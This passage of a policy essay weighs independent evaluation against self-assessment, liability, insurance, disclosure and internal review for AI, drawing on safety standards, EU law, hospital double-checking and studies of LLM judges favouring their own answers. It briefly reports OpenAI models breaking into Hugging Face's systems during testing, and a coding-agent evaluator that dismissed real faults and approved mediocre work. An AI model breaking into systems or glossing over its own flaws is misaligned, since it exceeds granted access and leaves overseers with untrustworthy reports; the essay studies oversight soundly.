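| $10 billion | Strict liability | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
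| $10 billion | Negligence | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

A negligence rule gives the middle-sized developer a stronger incentive because adopting the safeguard frees it from liability altogether. But a court can apply that rule only if it can tell what reasonable care would have been, and for a frontier model it would need expert evidence about tests and safeguards.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, wants AI governance to centre on liability but accepts that some harms would be too large for any court to enforce full compensation. As a partial remedy, Weil proposes punitive damages, or payments beyond the harm done, in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still could. This works only if smaller accidents come first. Weil also doubts that courts could deal with harms whose causes are too diffuse, such as AI-generated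 misinformation in an election.

Liability also relies on a separate judge, but a court rules only after the harm has occurred. The court does not depend on the developer for income, and it can compel the developer to produce documents that a hired evaluator might never see. The delay matters little if the harm is a wrong invoice, but a verdict can't undo a catastrophe. The threat of a verdict is also a limited deterrent to catastrophe, because the company can lose no more than its assets.

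### Insurance

A government can respond to this limit by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends this instead of certification by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to check developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain IVOs. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. Developers would also pay their insurers, but an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk.

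In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can observe how careful its client is. If the chances of harm are annual, the developer deciding whether to buy the $0.5 billion safeguard would pay a fair premium of $2 billion a year to insure the whole $100 billion without the safeguard, and $1 billion with it. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard even if its own assets were only $10 billion. If the insurer cannot tell whether the safeguard is in place, it must charge the same premium either way, so the developer saves nothing on its premium by buying the safeguard.

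Compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because an uninsured company at least risks its own assets. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to insure its nuclear plant for $1 billion. Once insured, the utility may decide against more frequent inspections or better training if these would not affect its premium.

Insurers currently do not know which AI models their clients run, how clients use them, or whether the safeguards clients describe exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. A fault in one widely used model could also produce thousands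 of claims at once, which would prevent insurers from spreading losses across unrelated clients as they usually do.

Most of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI, while the compulsory scheme would cover the developers. An insurer with a handful of very large clients could afford to study each one closely and could refuse cover to any that denied it access. But little capital is available to put at risk. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has roughly $300 million of cover, which is 0.3% of the harm in the example. If a catastrophe would cost far more than the insurer owns, the insurer has the same weakened incentive as an uninsured developer.

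Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but did the research before joining and without the company's money. Trout's best precedent is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. Unlike the nuclear insurers, insurers of AI can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails.

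One good forecast doesn't show that insurers will usually forecast well, and the threat of losing capital is slow to discipline them when disasters are rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and can undercut more careful competitors in the meantime. Insurers may also find defending against claims more profitable than preventing harm. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

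The insurer must also be a separate party. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, and if a law accepted such cover, the developer would again be judging its own risk. Trout considers these subsidiaries too dependent to act as a real check and prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the industry's companies would own together. Each company would help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to watch them, and no single company would control the board.

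Even with insurance, somebody still has to examine the model. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs so that insurers can find out what they are insuring, whereas the AI Frontiers essay presents insurance as a better alternative to IVOs that developers hire. The two proposals are compatible if the insurer hires the IVO. The IVO would then answer to a client that loses money when the IVO misses a danger.

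### Disclosure

Disclosure laws let developers assess themselves but require them to report what they find. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must describe their approach to using third parties to assess those risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but they do not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and does not require an outside audit either.

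Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such audits. Lawmakers kept the disclosure duties and added audits, so they evidently did not think that disclosure made a separate checker unnecessary.

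*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), defends California's approach in SB 53. The report argues that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

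This is a reasonable argument for not fixing evaluation methods in law while they are still changing, but a weaker one for doing without evaluators, because verification is half of the policy. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Disclosure leaves the separate check to whoever reads the documents. That reader needs enough detail to find a fault, the skill to recognise it and some power to act on it. A regulator, a journalist or a rival company might have all three, but publication does not guarantee that anyone will look. Outsiders seldom repeat even the checks open to them, as Reuel and colleagues found with benchmark scores. Readers also can't inspect what a company has good reason to keep secret, and those details matter most for the most dangerous abilities.

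Disclosure may do more good by supporting the other substitutes. When a company must report an incident, victims can sue more easily and insurers can price the risk more accurately. According to Trout, disclosure rules make it harder for companies and their cyber insurers to bury damaging incidents, so they put more effort into preventing them. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company's published account leaves out.

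### Internal review

Internal review assigns the check to company employees who did not build the product. The head of internal audit typically reports to a board committee, which approves the audit team's budget and appoints and dismisses its head, so the managers under review cannot easily suppress a finding. This works only if the directors understand the auditors' findings and are willing to delay a profitable release.

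In US federal agencies, as Vermeule explains, the law requires different staff to prosecute a case and to judge it, but it exempts the agency heads, who may order an investigation and later decide the case. A developer's auditors and product managers likewise answer to the same board, whose members have a duty to the company and usually want it to succeed. Internal separation can therefore stop a manager from hiding a problem from the directors, but the directors could still hide it from the public.

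The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Its report on third-party assessments lists three functions for them. First, an outsider can confirm the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing their design or checking whether the results support the conclusions. For example, a biologist might ask whether a test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Second, an outsider can test the model with its own methods. Third, it can supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Outsiders who only supply extra staff are helping with the self-assessment, so their work does not count as an independent check.

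The forum also acknowledges the limits of outside assessment. A reviewer who only reads documents may miss errors in how the developer ran its tests. Rerunning the tests takes time and computing power, and may require information that the developer cannot safely share. Few organisations can do this work well, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare.

This supports keeping internal review, which Anthropic and *Frontier AI Auditing* would also do. The disagreement is over who decides when to bring in an outsider. The forum describes assessments that developers may arrange "in appropriate contexts", at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. That leaves the decision to the developer, and a developer that is too confident in its own tests will see the least need for a second opinion. The forum's members would also bear the cost of compulsory assessments,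 so they have an interest in keeping assessments optional.

### Whether the separate party has gone or moved

A supporter of separate checkers can treat all this as a concession that assurance depends on someone outside the developer's control. Liability depends on a court, insurance on an insurer and disclosure on a reader, and none of them works if the developer controls that party. Internal review is the least independent option and gives outsiders the least reason for confidence. Courts, insurers and readers also need someone to inform them about the model. A judge hears expert witnesses, CSIS wants IVOs to inform insurers, and Illinois added auditors to its disclosure law. On this reading, the substitutes create demand for independent evaluation and do not replace it.

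On the other reading, a separate party can restrain a developer without evaluating its model before release. A court can order a refund for a faulty program that no outsider tested. Trout argues that an insurer can charge more as a client deploys AI more widely, even if it cannot judge the client's precautions, and that this discourages excessive risk. Mathematical proofs and other methods may reduce the need to trust any particular checker. If independent evaluation means an outsider's verdict before release, these examples show that people can sometimes rely on a product without that verdict.

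A separate checker is one option among several for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford to repair, which are most of the harms AI systems cause. This view is much less convincing for catastrophes, because the alternatives to a separate checker tend to fail together. The harm exceeds the developer's assets and any insurance it can buy, and the details readers would need are the most dangerous ones to publish.

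Governments can also combine methods. Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge of the risks and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. For AI, this would mean requiring an outside evaluation before release where the possible harm is too large to compensate, and still holding the developer liable for whatever the evaluator missed.

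## The case for matching independence to the stakes

Reserving outside evaluation for harms too large to compensate is one version of the broader view that checkers should be more independent of producers when errors could do more harm or are harder to spot. Difficulty matters because a program that rounds invoices wrongly can run for years before anyone notices, while one that crashes on its first invoice is caught before it does much damage. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), another part of the agency's accountability report, suggests that independent evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems.

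People who hold this view have to estimate how much a more independent checker would add in a given case and compare that with what the checker costs. They don't have to decide whether self-assessment is good or bad in general.

### When a separate check pays

A separate check is worth buying when

*p × s × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *s* is the extra share of errors that the separate check catches, *L* is the loss from each error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check.

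Suppose that an AI agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong. Its own check catches 50% of the errors, while a separate check catches 80% and costs $5 per output. In 1,000 outputs there are 20 errors, of which the agent would catch 10 and the separate checker 16. The firm therefore pays $5,000 to catch six more errors, which is worth it if each error would cost more than about $833. The separate check isn't worth it if the small firm's invoice program overcharges 10,000 customers by a cent each, a loss of $100, but it is if the tax authority would fine the firm $2,000.

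The difficulty of spotting an error affects *s*. When errors are obvious, the agent might catch 95% of them and a separate checker 98%, and the threshold rises to about $8,333. When errors are subtle, the figures might be 10% and 60%, and the threshold falls to $500. A separate checker that shares the agent's blind spots adds little. If it catches 55% of errors and the agent catches 50%, the check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $5,000.

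The same arithmetic shows why independence might come in degrees. Suppose an outside firm charges $200 per output and catches 90% of errors. Compared with the $5 checker, it catches an additional 10% of all errors for another $195 per output, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $97,500. Self-checking is then the best choice for losses up to $833, the $5 checker for losses between $833 and $97,500, and the outside firm for larger losses.

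The rule leaves out false alarms, but correcting for them makes only a small difference. If the $5 checker also rejects an extra 3% of the correct outputs, and each mistaken rejection costs $20 to sort out, the threshold rises from $833 to about $931. A much bigger problem is that the rule needs numbers that people may not have. A software team can count the errors in its last 1,000 outputs, but a new frontier model has no track record from which to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe.

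Suppose that a model might cause $100 billion of harm and that an audit would catch an extra 30% of such dangers. The audit is worth $3 million if the chance of the harm is one in 10,000, but only $30,000 if the chance is one in a million. The cheapest audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so they are worth buying only under the first estimate, and nobody can say with confidence which estimate is better. For rare and severe harms, engineers and lawmakers therefore tend to sort systems into broad classes and set how independent the evaluator must be for each class.

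### How safety engineers grade independence

The best-established scheme of this kind is IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down a machine in an emergency. Under the standard, each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL), and higher levels require greater reliability. Someone must also assess whether the system is safe enough, and higher levels require a more independent assessor. According to *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) by Intertek, which sells such assessments, this independence is meant to protect against people confirming their own beliefs as well as against technical error.

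Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted the scheme for American mines on behalf of a federal research institute.

| Level | What a failure may cause | Recommended assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An injury that needs non-emergency treatment, or minor repairs | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | A serious injury that needs emergency treatment, or a temporary shutdown | An independent person or department |
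| SIL 3 | A life-threatening injury, or a prolonged shutdown | An independent department or a third party |

An independent person is not directly responsible for the work under assessment, and an independent department is separate from the departments that are. A third party must have separate management and resources, but it can be a division or subsidiary of the same company. According to guidance from the standard's publisher, reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a skilled and separately managed in-house body may count as an independent organisation, while some companies may have to hire an outsider even to find an independent person. Safety engineers therefore accept the kind of internal team that Brundage and colleagues consider inadequate for frontier AI, and they do so at a level where lives are at risk.

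Sammarco and Fries list factors besides consequences that raise the grade, including greater complexity, a novel design or technology, and a lack of service history. Each of these makes errors harder to foresee or spot. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows that in the standard's 2010 edition, such factors help decide between two grades of assessor where the table allows either. A new frontier model is complex and novel and has no service history, so on this reasoning it would need a more independent assessor than a familiar device that could do the same damage.

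Experts don't all grade independence this way. Nunns points out in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, is more relaxed and does not tie the assessor's independence to the consequences of failure. Sammarco and Fries explain that safety standards draw on experience of deaths, injuries and near misses. That experience is a good reason to take the grades seriously, but it doesn't show how many more faults a third party finds than another department in the same organization.

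### What European law requires

The EU has written a similar idea into law, though it grades AI systems mainly by their use. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. In some cases the provider can do this alone, but in others it needs a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have approved to do such assessments.

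| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose provider has fully applied the EU's recognised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where no such standards exist, or where the provider has not applied them in full | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, including education, hiring, credit, critical infrastructure, policing and the courts | The provider |
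| AI in products that listed EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

If a biometric system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public regulator assesses it instead of a notified body. A system that changes substantially after its assessment must be assessed again.

Biometric providers may assess themselves if they follow a recognised standard. A clear standard leaves less room for a flattering interpretation and helps the provider catch more of its own errors, so an outside assessor adds less. It is harder to explain why makers of hiring software never need a notified body. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, so lawmakers there and in Brussels have judged the same use differently.

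Soder and Oueslati (2025) claim in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that EU law brings in independent third parties whenever risks are high, complex or uncertain. That is true of the syringes and boilers they mention, but Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the Act calls high-risk.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, moved the EU slightly further towards self-assessment. It left the rules for biometrics and the other listed uses unchanged but rewrote those for products. It makes clear that manufacturers do not need an outside assessment merely because a product contains a high-risk AI component, if the product's own law doesn't require one. To use a self-assessment option in that law, they must still apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

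The package also narrowed the class of high-risk components. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The package gave public authorities a stronger role in checking some systems. The European Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment of a high-risk system that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, or that forms part of a very large online platform. Notified bodies will carry out these assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the provider will pay them.

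None of this has taken full effect. The EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 because the standards and assessment systems were not ready, according to the law firm Cobalt.

### The EU's rule for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, come under a separate code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, as the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Companies that sign up to the chapter must have independent external evaluators test these models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article, gives the only two exceptions:

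- The developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the code is already established.
- The developer is unable to appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that developers must make reasonable efforts to find an evaluator before using the latter exception.

The exception for similar models is consistent with matching independence to the stakes. If outsiders have examined one model thoroughly, examining a near copy should find less that is new. The exception for a missing evaluator is not consistent with it, because a shortage of evaluators doesn't make a model safer. This exception may even apply most often to the most dangerous abilities, which few people are qualified to test. It also gives developers that want to avoid the check a reason to search half-heartedly. Soder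 and Oueslati foresaw the shortage while negotiators were still drafting the code, and proposed exempting a developer only if a four-week search found no evaluator.

Soder and Oueslati also make an economic argument for checking the model itself. Thousands of small European companies build products on a few large models, and they lack the bargaining power to demand safety certificates from the developers. One assessment of the model would serve all of them. In the cost rule, *L* then includes the losses of every company that relies on the model, while the developer pays *c* only once.

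Even where the code requires an evaluator, it leaves the depth of the evaluation unclear. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An evaluator with a few days and a public version of the model would catch much less than one who can study its inner workings, so two developers could both comply and end up with very different levels of safety.

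### A separate evaluator for a coding agent

For single outputs, people can compare checking with and without a separate evaluator. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes a system of three AI agents that builds an application from a short request. A planner expands the request into a specification, and a generator writes the code. An evaluator then opens the program, clicks through it as a user would and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the work goes back to the generator.

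Rajasekaran separated the roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently even when obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a plain yes or no. (This is one engineer's experience, and controlled experiments on self-checking give firmer evidence.) Separation was not enough by itself. In early runs the evaluator, also a Claude model, found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

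The test used Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9, while the full system took six hours and $200, according to a summary by the blogger yx-yan. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games ignored the controls. The full system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, at least up to a wall that was too high to jump over. The full system was worth the extra $191 if the buyer valued a working program at more than that.

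The comparison is weaker evidence about the evaluator alone, because the full system also had a planner, which turned one sentence into a list of 16 features. Each system was also run only once, which is a very small sample.

After Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran simplified the system and moved the evaluator's work from the end of each stage to the end of the build. The generator could now do many tasks alone that had once needed an evaluator, and on those the evaluator became "unnecessary overhead". It still helped on harder work. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that using an evaluator is "not a fixed yes-or-no decision".

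The cost rule predicts this. In the earlier illustration, if a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, the threshold for a separate check rises from $833 to about $3,333. Any fixed rule about which tasks need a checker will therefore go out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the same point about all the assumptions engineers build into such systems. But people also give better models more important work. If the loss per error grows as fast as the error rate falls, the case for a separate check is as strong as before.

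### What happens when everything needs a second check

Hospitals show what can go wrong when a requirement covers too much. Many ask a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is supposed to be independent, meaning the second nurse works out the dose from the original order before hearing the first nurse's answer.

In practice, double checks are rarely independent. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second. These checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

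The wider evidence is also thin. Koyama and colleagues reviewed studies comparing double with single checking and found insufficient evidence that double checking is associated with fewer errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises their review and adds that most of the studies did not establish whether the second checks were independent, so they may have measured the effect of second checks done only as a formality. The same article reports a 30% lower risk of missed doses where staff double-checked prescriptions, so the practice may well prevent some kinds of error.

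*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing children's wards, helps explain the shortcuts. Two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but the wards had too few people and too little time for two real checks. Some nurses also thought the second check was pointless for familiar drugs and patients, and one said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

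Supporters of proportionate checking can use this evidence in two ways. A check that has lost its independence has an *s* close to zero, so it wastes money however high the stakes. And a rule that covers everything may destroy the independence it requires. If a ward has 60 doses to give and one hour of a second nurse's time, the nurse can glance at every dose for a minute or check 15 properly for four minutes each. If the glances catch nothing, the ward should spend the hour on the 15 most dangerous doses.

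However, *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, found that units reported frequent errors more often when they double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, which are especially dangerous if someone makes a mistake. Of the 35 units that did this, 24 reported at least five errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 units that double-checked every drug. The odds of reporting that many errors were six times as high in the units that targeted their checks (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6).

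If targeted checking caused those errors, units with no double check should have done at least as badly. But only 9 of those 24 units reported frequent errors, a rate not significantly different from that of units that checked everything. Units that target their checks may treat sicker babies or be better at noticing and reporting mistakes, and the analysis did not adjust for such differences. The survey is still a reason for caution, because targeting works only if the list of dangerous cases is good, and even an ordinary drug can do serious harm at ten times the right dose.

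### The shortage of evaluators

AI evaluation in 2026 has a staffing problem much like the hospitals'. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some outside testers were getting days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Testers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Developers gave them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said this caused most of the other constraints.

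Tests were also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, considered building a harder cybersecurity test from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that Russia and North Korea also bid for them. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on the test.

Skilled people are scarce as well. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). If he is right, auditors need the same skills as developers to do a thorough audit, and have to recruit from the same market.

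If regulators required a full outside evaluation of every model and product, these few people would have to spread themselves as thinly as the nurses. That is a strong practical reason to send them to the most dangerous models first, but a weaker reason to keep the requirement narrow permanently, because the supply of evaluators depends partly on demand. Soder and Oueslati expect a mandate to attract new evaluation companies and lower costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors, but without a loss of quality. A sudden mandate could easily produce many new auditors who sign off with little scrutiny.

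The shortage also makes the timing of a check important. Axios reports that during safety testing in July, OpenAI's models, acting without human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important threshold, because a model whose aims conflict with its developer's could do harm during training or internal tests. A scheme that measures the stakes only at release would send evaluators to such a model too late.

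### Who decides how high the stakes are

Matching the independence of a check to the stakes requires someone to estimate the stakes. The producer is the obvious candidate because it knows the system best, but it would also save money and time if the estimate were low. Letting the producer make the estimate would reintroduce self-assessment, in a judgement that few outsiders ever see.

EU law gives the objection some support. A recital to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, part of the official explanation of the amendments, says that an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A company can therefore make a lighter assessment more likely by describing its product as a convenience feature. Developers can do much the same by claiming that their model is similarly safe to an approved one.

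Producers can also underestimate the stakes without being dishonest. A company that applies the cost rule for its own benefit will count only its own loss as *L*. That loss can't exceed its assets, so even a careful calculation would lead to too little checking against a catastrophe.

One reply is to have the assessor check the estimate too. In the mining scheme, the assessor reviews the manufacturer's declared SIL during the preliminary assessment and must report any levels that lack sufficient justification. Sammarco and Fries recommend doing this early, because a wrong level can lead to costly rework.

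The mining scheme has a gap, however, because the declared level also determines how independent the assessor should be. A manufacturer that wrongly declares SIL 1 may have one independent member of its own staff review the declaration, and the preliminary assessment is optional. An outsider should handle the classification in every case, even when the producer may do the rest of the assessment itself. Reviewing a classification takes much less work than evaluating a system, so scarce evaluators could cover many more products.

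Lawmakers can also use triggers that leave the producer little to estimate. The Act's list of high-risk uses partly does this, since a company can't easily deny that its hiring software is for hiring. The amended Act also makes it harder for a provider to benefit from how it describes its product, because a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended it for. Anthropic's proposed law relies on computing power and revenue or spending, which regulators can verify from records. However, such triggers measure harm only roughly. A small, cheap model trained for dangerous biology could fall below the computing threshold, while a large, harmless one could exceed it.

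Random inspection would cover some of the cases that fixed triggers miss. If a false declaration saves a developer $1 million and a regulator examines one declaration in ten, a fine of more than $10 million would make the false declaration unprofitable on average, provided that the inspectors recognise it and the developer can pay.

These replies deal with producers who bias an estimate that someone else could make more accurately. They don't help when nobody knows the stakes, as with the first model to have some new ability. The mining guidance supports a cautious default, since it treats novelty and a lack of service history as reasons for a more independent assessor. The producer would then have to justify a lighter check with evidence, including a record of safe use. Such a record builds up quickly for common faults. But a rare catastrophe is likely not to happen for many years even if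 the danger is real, so a developer could not justify a lighter check with a record of safe use.

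## Whether AI systems judge their own work worse than others do

The value of a separate check depends on *s*, the extra share of errors it catches. For everyday work, such as solving maths problems or answering questions about X-rays, researchers can approximate *s* by asking AI models to judge their own and other models' answers, then counting the mistakes. Studies from late 2025 and 2026 have results that seem to conflict, partly because they gave the models different tasks.

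### Why a fair test is difficult

If a model prefers its own answers to a rival's 70% of the time, it may be showing self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. It may also be judging correctly, if its answers really are better that often. A fair test therefore needs an independent check of which answers are correct, such as an answer key or a program that tests them. Researchers can then look only at cases where the model's own answer is wrong, because preferring that answer is a mistake.

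A model may pass its own wrong answer for reasons other than self-preference. Some judges are lenient and pass wrong answers from any source. A model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge other answers to that question poorly. For example, a model that wrongly rounds sales tax on every line of an invoice will pass any program with the same fault, whether it or another model wrote the program. To isolate self-preference, researchers have to compare how the judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats another model's wrong answer to the same question.

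A firm that relies on the check loses the same amount whether a false acceptance (passing a wrong output) comes from favouritism or from a blind spot, but the remedies differ. Hiding the author's identity might cure favouritism, but it won't correct a judge's misunderstanding of the tax rule.

### How much a check improves the answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, testing 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The models first solved the problems, then reasoned about proposed solutions and marked each one correct or incorrect. In self-checking, a model judged its own solutions. In same-family checking, it judged solutions from related models, as when a large Llama model from Meta judges a smaller one. In cross-family checking, it judged solutions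 from unrelated models, as when a Llama model judges one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A checker's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. If a model solves 90% of problems correctly, a checker that accepts everything will be right 90% of the time and improve nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore measured verifier gain:

*verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy*

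This measure is the improvement a user could eventually expect if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested 144 solver-checker pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and confirmed that the measure predicts real improvements.

In an invented example, a model attempts 100 problems and gets 60 right.

| | Self-check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 57 of 60 (95%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
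| Wrong answers accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 57 of 81 (about 70%) | 54 of 66 (about 82%) |
| Verifier gain | About 10 points | About 22 points |

The outside check rejects twice as many correct answers as the self-check, so the solver has to retry more often. It still produces about twice the gain because it accepts only half as many wrong answers.

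In the study, self-checking produced the smallest gains, same-family checking produced larger ones, and cross-family checking produced the largest. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from self-checking. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from models in other families. Two of the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-checking.

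This could be a sign of bias. Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. But they also suggest that some models correct all the mistakes they can detect while solving a problem, so even an unbiased second check would find few more. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

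The comparison also somewhat overstates the advantage of cross-family checking. A strong model's cross-family score averages over many solvers, including weak ones, whose errors are more numerous and probably easier to catch. When the model checks its own work, the only errors to catch are those a strong model makes. A firm that replaces a strong model's self-check with a different checker should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the averages suggest.

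Checking also helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. Checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding it, but checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a model that didn't know the answer the first time has little to check it against.

### Favouritism or blind spots

A model that misreads a medical scan once may well misread it again when it checks its own answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available image-reading models on five sets of medical questions. Each model answered the questions, then judged its answers in a new session with no record of how it had reached them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

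To test whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without telling it who had written them. Every model favoured its own errors, with odds of accepting a wrong answer between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the judge had written it, after adjusting for each judge's leniency and how easily each model's errors got past judges in general. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept roughly 78% to 93% of its own.

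The adjustments do not rule out blind spots as a possible cause. A judge can often spot another model's error because it read the same image correctly, but its own errors are by definition on images it misread. Jin and colleagues also asked models to answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, and 79.0% of the new answers were the same as the original error or compatible with it. The models could not have been favouring answers they did not see, so misreading probably caused much of the problem.

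Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two causes more directly. They repeated four earlier experiments in which a judge chose between its own answer and another model's, and focused on cases where the judge's answer was worse. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's, also worse than the alternative, and asked the judge to choose again. If a judge chooses its own worse answer 50% of the time and the third model's worse answer to the same question 45% of the time, authorship can explain only the five-point difference.

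Across 37,448 such comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. Roytburg and colleagues do not conclude that self-preference is a myth, and the results varied a great deal between models:

- On a mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B had chosen its own wrong answers about 33% of the time, but it was nearly five points more likely to choose another model's wrong answers.
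- On a test of general knowledge, the much larger Qwen2.5 72B had chosen its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19 points of that remained after the correction.
- When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries.

Larger models tended to show more self-preference, as in earlier research, and the models studied are now well behind the best. The low average is therefore only limited reassurance about the most capable models.

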